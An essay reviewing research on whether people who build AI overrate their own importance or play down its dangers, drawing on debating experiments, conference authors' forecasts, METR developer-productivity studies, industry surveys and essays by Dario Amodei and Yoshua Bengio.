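
Schroeder's experiments with managers are closer to what critics say about AI companies. Teams searched for words in a puzzle while a "manager" coordinated them or shouted encouragement. Afterwards everyone estimated how many words the team had found and how many it would have found without them. Managers believed their teams would have done significantly worse, although those teams found about as many words as teams with a passive observer. In one version, the researchers secretly told managers to harm their team, for example by calling out words that were not in the puzzle. These managers overestimated the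 damage they did as much as helpful managers overestimated their help.

This result comes closest of any in these experiments to the self-importance hypothesis, because people overrated their own effect whether it was good or bad. An AI executive who says the world is safer because his company is at the frontier is making the same kind of comparison, but there is no team with a passive observer to check his claim against. The managers overrated their own influence on the puzzle, though nobody tested whether they also overrated the puzzle's importance. Team members can claim shares of the credit that add up to 140% and still judge correctly how much the project matters.

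### Heroic stories and the wish to be a helper

Developers who overrate themselves would overrate AI too only if they linked their own importance to that of their work. A heroic narrative makes that link, because a hero needs a worthwhile quest.

In *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (2023), Rogers, Chicas and colleagues studied what people gain from such stories. The mythologist Joseph Campbell had identified a common plot, the "hero's journey", in stories from many cultures. The researchers reduced it to seven elements: a protagonist, a change of circumstances, a quest, allies, challenges, personal growth and a legacy. They then asked 592 Americans, recruited to be nationally representative, how far they agreed with 21 statements such as "I am a hero on a journey" and "I will have a lasting impact on others."

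People who scored higher on the heroic scale also found their lives more meaningful. The standardised coefficient was 0.74, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicted the other. Some of this association is probably due to overlapping wording, since the heroic scale includes a question about whether one's life has a clear objective and the measure of meaning includes questions about life goals. When the researchers allowed for nine related characteristics, including grit and openness to experience, the coefficient fell to 0.42. That is still considerable, but a survey can't show whether the heroic story produces the sense of meaning or the other way round.

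Rogers and colleagues therefore ran experiments that prompted people to rewrite their life stories around the seven elements. This increased their sense of meaning, apparently because it made them think about important parts of their lives and connect them in a coherent story. A supplementary study used the stories people tell about their careers. In another experiment, people who had retold their lives this way also saw more meaning in ambiguous strings of letters, so the effect may extend to how people see things unrelated to their own lives. However, interpreting strings of letters is very different from forecasting the effects of AI.

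If the results carry over to AI developers, a heroic story about their work gives them a sense of meaning that they could lose if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The story doesn't obviously make them expect extinction. The hero has to win, so it suits people who think their own team can make AI safe. Someone could find just as much meaning in a quest to cure cancer with AI, and might prefer not to hear about the dangers at all.

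People can also be vain about their kindness. Psychologists have usually described narcissists as thinking they are cleverer or more capable than everyone else. In *Communal Narcissism*, Gebauer, Sedikides and colleagues (2012) identified people who have the same desire for grandeur, esteem, entitlement and power, but satisfy it by thinking of themselves as exceptionally caring. A typical thought is "I am the most helpful person." In five studies covering 16 samples, most recruited online, the researchers developed a questionnaire to measure this trait. People's scores were stable over time and largely independent of their scores for classic narcissism. When people in groups rated themselves and one another, communal narcissists rated themselves highly on qualities such as warmth and helpfulness, but the other members gave them low ratings.

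Sedikides and Gebauer later reviewed the research and concluded that communal narcissism is real, but they had helped propose the concept, so their review is not fully independent. In *Communal collective narcissism*, Żemojtel-Piotrowska, Piotrowski and colleagues extended the idea to groups by studying people who have a grandiose view of their own group's benevolence. This view predicted their attitudes to issues such as humanitarian aid better than the classic kind of group narcissism did. Members of such a group inside an AI company would probably be prone to the own-project exemption, because they would feel sure that they in particular could be trusted with a dangerous technology.

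Work by Rogers and colleagues and by Gebauer and colleagues supports the claims that heroic stories are rewarding and that some people greatly overrate their own benevolence. But neither group measured how people judge risk, so it is conjecture that these feelings raise or lower anyone's estimate of danger.

### What happens when people argue an assigned side

The evidence for self-persuasion is much better, because researchers have measured beliefs directly. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The debaters argued 19 motions on subjects such as geoengineering and the regulation of technology companies. Tournaments of this kind assign teams to sides at random, then give them 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up.

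Just before the speeches began, the researchers asked debaters about facts that would help one side or the other. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen travel area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the probability that one side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. They then divided up to €10 between a charity connected with the motion and a neutral one.

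Debaters could win a cash prize for the first two kinds of answer. A debater who gave a statement an 80% probability had a 96% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 36% chance if it was false. This rule gives people the best chance of winning when they report exactly what they believe, so slanting their answers towards their own side would have lost them money on average.

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides gave the same answers to the factual questions on average. Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to make their average answers differ.

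| What the debaters were asked about | Gap between sides before the debate | The same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that help one side | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 | 5.1 percentage points |
| Which side would win in other rooms | 5.9 percentage points | 0.23 | 7.9 percentage points (online only) |
| Donations, on a scale from −4 to 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

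The gap in donations before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance, but the other two gaps were clear. With a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, a typical debater in favour of a motion would rate facts that helped the motion as more likely than about 60% of the debaters against it did. Adjudicators, who answered the same factual questions but had no side to argue, gave answers between those of the two sides, so both sides had moved. Still, the side people had drawn would explain less than 2% of the variation in their answers about facts.

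These effects are much smaller than those in the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated an average of 0.18 standard deviations for their own three measures, compared with 0.87 across seven earlier studies. They suggest that journals may have favoured striking results, and that laboratory researchers may have chosen topics on which people are easy to sway. The effect also varied by topic at the tournaments. For factual beliefs, it was 0.83 standard deviations for a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, 0.25 for one about breaking up technology platforms, and −0.28 for one about seizing empty homes, where debaters leaned towards the facts that helped their opponents. An average over 19 motions is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with AI.

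In the best-known laboratory studies, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to negotiate a settlement in a fictitious lawsuit. In the 1993 study, 160 participants argued for one party or the other. Compared with those on the defendant's side, those on the claimant's side expected a judge to award $14,527 more and put a fair settlement $17,710 higher. In the 1995 study, 94 participants did the same kind of task, but some learned which side they were on before reading the case materials and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew in advance disagreed more, by about one standard deviation. Everyone ended up with a side to argue, so the extra disagreement must have arisen while they were reading.

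Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment in 2019. They found effects that were still substantial but about half as large, at 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations compared with 1.09 and 0.93 in the original. Schwardmann and colleagues knew of no other exact replication among the laboratory studies they compared, so there is some reason to doubt the remaining large estimates.

An engineer who studied the arguments about AI risk before she thought of working in the industry resembles the participants who read the case before learning their side. A colleague who first met those arguments after signing his contract already had a side when he read them. If the two now disagree, the opinion she formed before joining is probably better evidence about the risk than his, provided that nothing important has been discovered since.

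### Experience, money and an hour of debate

Schwardmann and colleagues tested several versions of an argument that insiders might make, that they are experts with every reason to get things right. The gap in factual beliefs was 10 percentage points among debaters with below-median experience and 4 among the more experienced. Success at past tournaments made a similar difference. But neither experience nor success reduced debaters' overconfidence in the side they had drawn. Perhaps AI experts are also less easily misled about particular facts than about the strength of the overall case, which is what governments usually ask them about.

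At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but this could easily have been chance. Even with €50 at stake, the rule hardly punished small errors. If a debater talked herself into thinking a statement was 57% likely to be true, when she would otherwise have said 50%, she lowered her chance of winning by half a percentage point. That cost her about 25 cents on average, and the researchers paid out on only two of her answers. The experiment therefore shows that a tenfold increase in a small cost does little, but not what people would believe if an error could ruin them.

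An hour of debate had no consistent effect on how far apart the two sides were. The factual gap narrowed a little, the other two widened a little, and all three changes could have been due to chance. The debaters had been listening, since the number of opposing arguments they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters on politically convenient facts also shrank, from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 afterwards. Everyone had spent the hour defending the side they drew, which for many meant arguing against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that people stay divided because they keep having to argue. At the online tournaments, four-fifths of the effect on factual beliefs remained on the second day.

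Much of this can happen without any ego. By the time they answered the first questions, debaters had thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. The debaters had looked for arguments on their own side and then failed to allow for how one-sided their search had been. An engineer who prepares her company's reply to a critical report could do the same without thinking about money or glory.

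Adjudicators, most of them experienced debaters themselves, predicted a gap of 10.5 points between the two sides' factual beliefs at the online tournaments. The actual gap was 7.8 points. So knowing that arguing for a position can change a debater's own beliefs does not seem to prevent it. Debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got slightly higher marks, which is weak evidence that sincerity makes people more persuasive. If it does, a company that picks its most persuasive employees to speak for it will tend to pick people who already believe in its position.

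### Bias that people approve of

Unlike debaters, who have no moral duty to believe in the side they drew, people who work on AI often feel that their beliefs have moral consequences, and this may lead to a different kind of bias. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found that people often recognize that they are reasoning towards a conclusion they want when their motive is moral. Most psychologists have assumed that people must hide such reasoning from themselves, because they would be embarrassed to notice it.

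Cusimano and Lombrozo first asked two online samples of Americans, with 122 and 225 people, about propositions such as whether God exists and whether genetically modified foods are safe. Participants rated how strongly they believed each one, how much evidence they had for it, and how morally good it was to believe it. The moral ratings helped predict what people believed and how justified they felt, even after the researchers controlled for how much evidence people thought they had. People's ratings of their own evidence are imprecise, so the moral ratings might have picked up evidence that the evidence ratings missed. Partly for this reason, the researchers used different measures and propositions in the two samples, and the results were consistent.

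In three further studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo induced people to reason in a morally biased way and then asked them about it. Participants recognised that moral considerations had influenced them but still judged their reasoning ideal. Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people usually see bias more readily in others than in themselves, but that difference disappeared in these studies. Participants also approved of demanding more evidence for a belief if it seemed morally risky to hold. Cusimano and Lombrozo call this bias because the risk of holding a belief doesn't affect whether it is true, but they take no position on whether people should avoid it.

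A safety researcher could easily reason this way. If she wrongly judges a system dangerous, her company loses some sales, but if she wrongly judges it safe, people may die. So she examines reassuring results more strictly than alarming ones, and would say so if asked. Her caution makes sense as a rule for decisions. A company may have good reason to hold back a system that has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and it can do so without calling the chance 20%. If she reports 20% as her forecast, a government that adds its own margin of safety will count the same caution twice.

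Moral motives can also make people underrate the danger. An engineer who expects AI to find treatments for dying patients may think it irresponsible to dwell on risks if doing so could delay those treatments. Loyalty can have a similar effect. In earlier work, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people regard beliefs that are disloyal to others as unjustified, even when the beliefs rest on impartial reasoning. Someone who feels that way about her teammates will find it hard to conclude that they are careless, which would produce the own-project exemption even without pride.

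If these findings hold for AI insiders, it may be worth asking them which conclusion about AI they would feel guilty for believing. Few will admit that shares or status have affected their judgement, and they may not know it themselves. But they may be quite willing to answer this question, and a listener could use the answer to decide which way to suspect them of leaning.

### Developers choose their side and keep it

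The debating results are convincing because debaters were assigned their sides at random, but this also makes the results hard to apply to AI developers. A debater may have to defend a motion she dislikes, so her views can shift a long way towards it. An AI developer usually agreed with her employer to some extent before she applied. Her views may therefore have less room to shift, in which case self-persuasion would add little to the difference that selection had already made. Or she may find favourable arguments more easily because she already believes some of them, and her views may shift further than a debater's would.

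The comparison is harder still because debaters prepared for 15 minutes and had a new motion within hours, whereas a developer may argue for the same company for years. The effect could level off almost immediately, or grow if repeatedly defending a belief makes people persist in it, so the seven points cannot be multiplied by the number of working days. Developers also see test results and failures, which should correct some of their errors, while the debaters could not look anything up. Schwardmann and colleagues leave the effect of long-lasting reasons to persuade an open question.

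A debater argues one side to one panel of judges, but it isn't clear which side a developer is on. In a single week, someone at an AI company might tell a regulator that the product is safe, an investor that it will transform the economy, and a job candidate that the technology is so dangerous that careful people must build it first. If she came to believe these arguments, the first would lead her to underrate the danger, the second would mostly raise her estimate of the benefits, and the third would lead her to overrate the danger. Self-persuasion therefore supports the denial hypothesis for some jobs and the self-importance hypothesis for others, and a fair test would need to record what each person has to argue and to whom.

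An AI company could run part of that test itself. Before releasing a system, it could randomly assign engineers to write the case for or against release, then ask both groups how likely particular failures are in the next three months. The participants would be developers with their own shares and reputations at stake. The company could check their forecasts after three months and pay them for accuracy, which is impossible with forecasts of extinction.

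## Measurements of how technology workers rate their own work

The debaters and museum visitors in those experiments had little in common with people who build AI. Other researchers have asked engineers, machine learning researchers and technology executives about their own work. Researchers can show that these workers overrate their work only by checking the answers against something else, such as a conference's decisions or a record of hours worked. They must also ask people in other jobs the same question to show that technology workers overrate their work more than others do. Very few studies do both.

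### How useful most people think their jobs are

A programmer who says her work is good for society isn't unusual. In *Socially Useless Jobs*, Dur and van Lent analysed an international survey in which more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries responded in 2015 to the statement "My job is useful to society." About 75% agreed, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 8% disagreed. If three-quarters of AI researchers called their work useful, they would be rating it no more favourably than workers in general do.

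Almost no firefighters, teachers or health workers considered their work useless, compared with more than 14% of finance managers and of sales, marketing and public relations professionals. The share among economists was also one of the 20 highest. Public-sector workers were about six percentage points less likely than private-sector workers to call their jobs useless, so an AI company's staff are most fairly compared with other private-sector workers.

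The wording of the question also matters. *'Bullshit' After All?* (Walo, 2023) uses a US survey of 1,811 people in 21 types of job. According to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, 19% of them said their work "never" or "rarely" gave them a feeling of doing something useful or having a positive impact on society. That is more than twice Dur and van Lent's 8%, but people can believe their job is useful and still seldom feel that it is. Among people with similar autonomy, routine and management, Walo found that those in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to feel useless. The university doesn't name computing among the worst occupations, but this doesn't show that programmers feel more useful than average.

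Neither study can show whether people rate their own work correctly. Dur and van Lent say that objective measures of a job's usefulness are hard to find and may not exist. They do show that people have a motive to believe their work is useful. About 77% of workers said that having a useful job was important to them. Among people who cared about this, those who thought their own job useless were less proud of it and less satisfied, by almost half a standard deviation, after allowing for pay and working conditions. An engineer who came to doubt the value of AI could expect to lose some of that satisfaction, and in the economists' models people protect beliefs that give them this sort of comfort.

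### Authors' forecasts for their own papers

NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference, and publishing there can make a researcher's career. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh et al., 2022) reports a survey of authors from a few days after the 2021 submission deadline. The survey asked how likely their papers were to be accepted and reminded them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median answer was 70%, and the conference then accepted 25.8% of submissions.

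The researchers received 9,907 forecasts, covering more than two-thirds of the papers. Of these forecasts, 27% were for papers that were accepted, so the respondents were not unusually successful. Authors who gave their paper up to a 35% chance of acceptance were about right on average. Above that level, papers with higher forecasts were no more likely to be accepted. More than one in twenty forecasts was 100%.

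Rastogi and colleagues measured the errors with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% for every paper would always score 0.25. Authors invited to review papers averaged 0.36, and the more senior people invited to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33, so even the most experienced group would have done better by answering 50% every time. Men averaged 0.40 and women 0.44. The difference is small, but it doesn't fit the idea that this is mainly a problem of male ego.

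Reviewers are also unpredictable, which should have made authors more cautious. The organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. If each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, a paper accepted by one had only about a 54% chance of being accepted by the other. Before review, the median author gave their own paper a higher chance of acceptance than that.

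This looks like self-enhancement, but other explanations could account for part of it. If Van den Steen is right, researchers will tend to overrate the topics and methods they chose. Some may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, although the organisers had promised that none would. The study also had no comparison group from another field. The nearest comparison that Rastogi and colleagues cite is a survey by Gardner and colleagues at an engineering education conference in 2010 and 2011, in which 75% of authors rated their paper above the average of the reviewers' ratings. Only 60 authors replied, but their answers suggest that this kind of optimism is not unique to machine learning.

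An author can overrate her chance of acceptance without overrating her paper's importance. She may judge the paper correctly but expect too much of the reviewers, or she may think it modest work of a kind that reviewers like. Authors were told that their forecast need not reflect the paper's actual quality. Those with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. In 7% of the pairs that they ordered clearly on both questions, they gave the paper they ranked higher for contribution a lower chance of acceptance.

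When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, its decision contradicted the author's ranking 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. But co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed about which contributed more almost as often, 32% of the time, so it is hard to say what an unbiased author would have thought. Rankings also can't reveal inflated opinions, because an author who considers all her papers brilliant can put them in the same order as one who considers them all mediocre.

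After authors had seen the initial reviews, Rastogi and colleagues asked them whether their opinion of their paper had changed. In over 30% of the responses about papers the conference later rejected, authors said their opinion had improved. They may have taken in the praise and discounted the criticism. But the response rate was only 12%, some authors with bad reviews had already withdrawn their papers, and a reviewer who recommends rejection may still point out a strength the author had missed.

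### Engineers' ratings of themselves

The best-known figures on engineers come from a study Todd Zenger published in 1992. SmartPlanet's *Q&A* on self-assessment reports that 32% of the engineers at one high-tech company and 42% at another placed themselves in the top 5%. If they were comparing themselves with their colleagues, at most 5% of each company's engineers could be right, so at least 37 of every 42 who made the claim at the second company were wrong. As with overclaiming, the total is enough to show the error without knowing how good any particular engineer was.

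Many people can reasonably think themselves better than average, as the drivers who had not yet had an accident did, but that can't explain ratings this high. If each engineer estimated the probability that she was in the top 5%, and these estimates were right on average, they would average 5%. At most 10% of the engineers could then put their own probability at 50% or higher. Four times that share claimed to be in the top 5% at the second company. Different standards could still explain some of the excess. One engineer may value speed and another care, and each may be outstanding by her own standard.

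Zenger's result is therefore fairly strong evidence that technology workers overrate their own skill, but it doesn't show whether they overrate the importance of what they were building.

Engineers are not unusual in overrating themselves. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) reviews studies in which most managers and most college professors said their work was above average. Clerical and technical workers at General Electric also overestimated how they compared with their colleagues, and truck drivers consistently overestimated how many miles they drove each week. In *Flawed Self-Assessment* (2004), a review of psychological research, David Dunning, Chip Heath and Jerry Suls found that people's ratings of their own skill are often only weakly related to their performance, and that others sometimes predict a person's performance better than that person does.

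Overconfidence can persist even in people who get precise and frequent feedback. Tournament chess players have an official rating that rises and falls with their results, yet many believe they deserve a higher one. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which at least 90% of the overconfident players failed to reach, within a year, the rating they thought they deserved. AI researchers get much less feedback on whether their work will matter than chess players get on how well they play.

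These studies don't establish whether engineers overrate themselves more than other people do. Claiming to be in the top 5% is more extreme than claiming to be above average, but the managers and professors were not asked the same question and might have answered it the same way.

### Developers' estimates of how much AI helps them

In the first half of 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether developers can tell how much AI speeds up their work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had an average of five years' experience on the large software projects used in the study. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI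 for each task. The developers reported how long they spent on each task, and most also recorded their screens. The researchers also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and paid them more for more accurate predictions.

| Estimate | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
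| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. Because the study had so few participants, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts the developers' belief that AI had sped them up.

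Misplaced enthusiasm for AI explains this error better than ego does. The developers were judging tools that other people had made, and they could have flattered themselves by believing they were too skilled to need help. The economists had never worked on the projects and had no programmer's pride at stake, yet their forecast was further off than the developers'. The machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, did no worse than the economists. All these groups apparently believed that AI made programming faster, and the developers still believed it after months of working with and without AI.

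That slowdown has probably ended. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment on newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI and the new ones 4% less, though both results were too imprecise to rule out a small slowdown. The results probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but two with AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

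Developers had some idea of where AI would help, even though those in the first experiment had been wrong about whether it helped overall. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that they worked three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) also asked in three ways how much more *valuable* AI had made their work, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value differ because AI makes some unimportant tasks so easy that people begin doing them. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive display in an afternoon that would once have taken her a week but adds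 little to her project. People who talk only about speed may therefore give an inflated impression of what they have achieved without saying anything false.

The survey had no measurements to compare these answers with, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. It suspected the same of two more. A fifth did seem to have AI systems doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of the respondent's output rather than its value. METR could not judge the other two.

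METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that they corrected their estimates with the first experiment in mind, though they may have corrected too far or do work that AI helps less with. If METR is right, learning about a specific, measured error may reduce it, although knowing about a bias only in general terms had not seemed to protect the debaters.

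People who make AI tools have a stronger motive to praise them than people who only use them. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains in company surveys, and suggests that they may be counting time saved on tasks they would not otherwise have done. That explanation does not involve loyalty to the company. METR would like to see a survey like its own inside the major AI companies, which could help show whether people who build the tools rate them more highly than other users do.

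### Whether technology has been good for society

The charge against AI insiders is mostly about their work's effects on the world, which can't be measured by timing tasks. In 2019 the British think tank Doteveryone commissioned a survey of 1,010 people in digital, data and technology jobs, only some of whom worked in AI. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports that 90% thought technology had been good for them personally and 81% thought it had been good for society.

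Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey* included a parallel survey of 2,234 members of the public. Miller and Coldicutt describe the technology workers as significantly more positive than the public, although most of the public also regarded technology as a force for good. In a later Doteveryone survey, reported by Computer Weekly, 81% of the public said the internet had improved life for people like them, but only 58% said it had been good for society. That survey took place in a different year and asked about the internet rather than technology in general, so comparing it with the survey of workers does not reliably show how much more optimistic the industry is.

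Doteveryone's figures show enthusiasm among technology workers, but even exact figures would not show that the workers were wrong or that they were self-enhancing. They might know more about the benefits, or they might have gone into technology because they already liked it. Using the European Social Survey, Be'ery and Epstein (2025) found in *The high-tech elite?* that technology workers put more weight on openness to change and individualism than other people did, though they were neither a uniform group nor completely distinct from everyone else. Hebrew University's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* adds that these values may partly reflect how many technology workers are young, affluent, well-educated men. It would be fairer to compare them with young, affluent, well-educated men in law or medicine than with the public.

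Despite this enthusiasm, 28% of respondents in the same survey said they had seen their employer make a decision about a technology that they thought could harm people or society. Among those working in AI, the figure was 59%, and 27% of the AI workers who had seen such a decision said they had left the company as a result. AI was the technology that respondents were most excited about, but almost a quarter also named it as the most worrying technology of the next decade. These answers are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the denial hypothesis. The survey would also have missed anyone so disillusioned that they had left the industry.

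Some other answers fit the own-project exemption better. Among AI workers who had reported a concern, 93% said it had been resolved satisfactorily, compared with 79% among all technology workers who had reported one. AI workers also considered company policies the most effective way to make people consider a technology's consequences, whereas technology workers as a whole preferred government regulation. Perhaps AI companies did respond better to complaints, or perhaps people who had decided to stay wanted to believe that the problem was over. The numbers are small, since only 287 people in the whole survey had seen a decision that worried them. Miller and Coldicutt also did not report whether respondents thought AI would do more good than harm on balance, which surveys of AI researchers have since asked.

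### The public language of the richest people in technology

Critics who accuse the industry of having a messiah complex usually mean its executives. In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) studied the people on *Forbes*'s 2017 list of the 100 richest in technology. They asked all 100 for interviews and got one, so they turned to what these people had published. Thirty had verified English-language Twitter accounts, and the researchers compared 49,790 of their tweets with the same number from randomly chosen American users.

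The billionaires used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets, about twice as many as the ordinary users. Brockmann and colleagues take this as evidence of a meritocratic view of the world, in which people get what their talent and effort deserve. But their method ignores context, and their list of merit words includes "great", "value", "edge" and "plus". "Great" was one of the two words that the billionaires used most, so a founder who announced a great new product would have counted as talking about merit. The billionaires also used words from a separate list about achievement roughly twice as often, 19,431 times compared with 9,439. That may only show that people who run companies tweet about business more than most people do. Executives in banking or retail would have been a better comparison group.

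Brockmann and colleagues examined the claim that technology leaders see themselves as having a mission by comparing them with other rich people. Seventeen of the technology leaders had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half their fortune, and had written letters explaining why. The researchers conclude that technology billionaires often promise to "make the world a better place", but that other extremely wealthy people do so too. The technology letters were shorter and, for their length, had more positive words and fewer negative ones. In their discussion, the researchers also describe the technology signatories as having a more expansive and positive vision of philanthropy. With only 17 letters, a few enthusiastic writers could account for much of the difference.

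Brockmann and colleagues also analysed the mission statements of 60 charitable foundations set up by people on the list. Those of internet entrepreneurs, the youngest group, scored 3.7 on their measure of positive emotion, compared with 2.2 for the software generation and 0.7 for the oldest group, who had made their money in hardware. The youngest group's most used word was "can", while the oldest favoured "research". A heroic narrative growing stronger with each generation could explain these differences, but so could a change in the style of mission statements. Younger philanthropists have also had less time to learn the limits of what their money can do.

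Brockmann and colleagues believe that most of these people are sincere and that their philanthropy is not mere hypocrisy, but the researchers acknowledge that public relations staff may have written some of the tweets. Counting words can't establish what a billionaire believes, much less whether the belief is inflated. Testing for inflation would require comparing what the foundations promised with what they later achieved, and doing the same for foundations set up by people who made their money in other industries, such as property or oil.

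## What AI builders have written and done

Nobody has measured how highly the founders of AI companies rate their own importance, but some of them have written about it at length. Researchers have also tried to explain why they once ignored the dangers of their work, and a few people have left well-paid jobs because of those dangers. An essay is good evidence of how its author wants to be seen, weaker evidence of what the author privately believes, and weaker still of why, since people can't observe everything that influences them. Decisions about jobs and shares are harder to fake, but most have more than one possible motive.

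### Prophets, battle plans and the bomb

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected to heroic narratives almost two years before Ball did. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the good that AI could do, he explained that he usually talks about the risks instead, partly to avoid grandiosity. He disliked how company leaders and public figures in AI risk talked as if they had to bring about the new age single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to imagine companies shaping the world on their own, or to treat engineering goals as religious ones. He also thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what one has invested in.

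So at least one founder knew about the charge and took it seriously, though knowing about a bias doesn't reliably protect anyone from it. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be, and that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. High estimates of both kinds fit the self-importance hypothesis, but they would also follow from any sound argument that AI will soon be very powerful. He also rejected the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days and discussed what would slow it down, including experiments on living cells and clinical trials, all of which he could have left out if he only wanted AI to seem momentous.

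His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is about the dangers of AI, and its tone is more heroic. Amodei describes AI as a rite of passage for the human species, proposes a "battle plan" to defeat the risks, and writes that he is focused on them day and night. The essay has several elements of the hero's journey that Rogers and colleagues describe, including the quest and the challenges. But the protagonist is mostly humanity, and Amodei again warns against quasi-religious thinking, this time among people who consider doom inevitable. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

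A passage by Amodei shows how pride in expertise can make someone less alarmed. He writes that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often tidy theories of AI behaviour turn out to be wrong. This flatters builders, and a critic could fairly call it the myth of superior insight that Ball complained about. Amodei uses the point against people who think powerful AI will inevitably seek power over humans. He considers that outcome a real risk but denies that theory alone can show that it is probable.

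He is less flattering to his own industry when he discusses power. He ranks those he fears might use AI to seize power, and puts AI companies fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He admits that this is awkward for the head of an AI company to say, and calls for close scrutiny of how such companies are run. The admission goes against his company's interest, but only mildly, because he ranks AI companies last and doesn't single out Anthropic.

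Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, has drawn several comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety* quotes him as wanting to develop safe AI "like a Manhattan project", but for the benefit of the world rather than for war. In a 2023 interview for Time's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared learning that his life's work might be catastrophic to learning that he had been building a bomb. He has also cited the failed American offer of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control.

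Counting references to the Manhattan Project would be a poor way to measure anyone's vanity. The comparison associates AI researchers with famous physicists, but only the first of these uses is a conventional heroic narrative. The second is about guilt and the third is about failure.

### Bengio's and Carlsmith's accounts of their own biases

Bengio also gives an unusually detailed account of denial, using himself as the example, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He writes that most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing valuable work. This self-image gives them energy, so the thought that their work could be greatly destructive is painful. They either put the thought aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments.

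Yoshua Bengio read the case for existential risk in 2019, in a draft of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument about AI systems whose goals differ from human intentions, but he kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was too impressed to dismiss it. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. By the summer of 2023, he was 90% confident that it was 5 to 20 years away.

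An engineer who checks a frightening result for flaws more carefully than a reassuring one reasons in much the same way. But the reassuring arguments were better before 2022 than they look now. As Bengio points out, the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them, and nobody knew what kind of system would need safeguards. He changed his mind within months of seeing strong evidence. Wishful thinking probably delayed the change, but we can't tell from his essay by how much.

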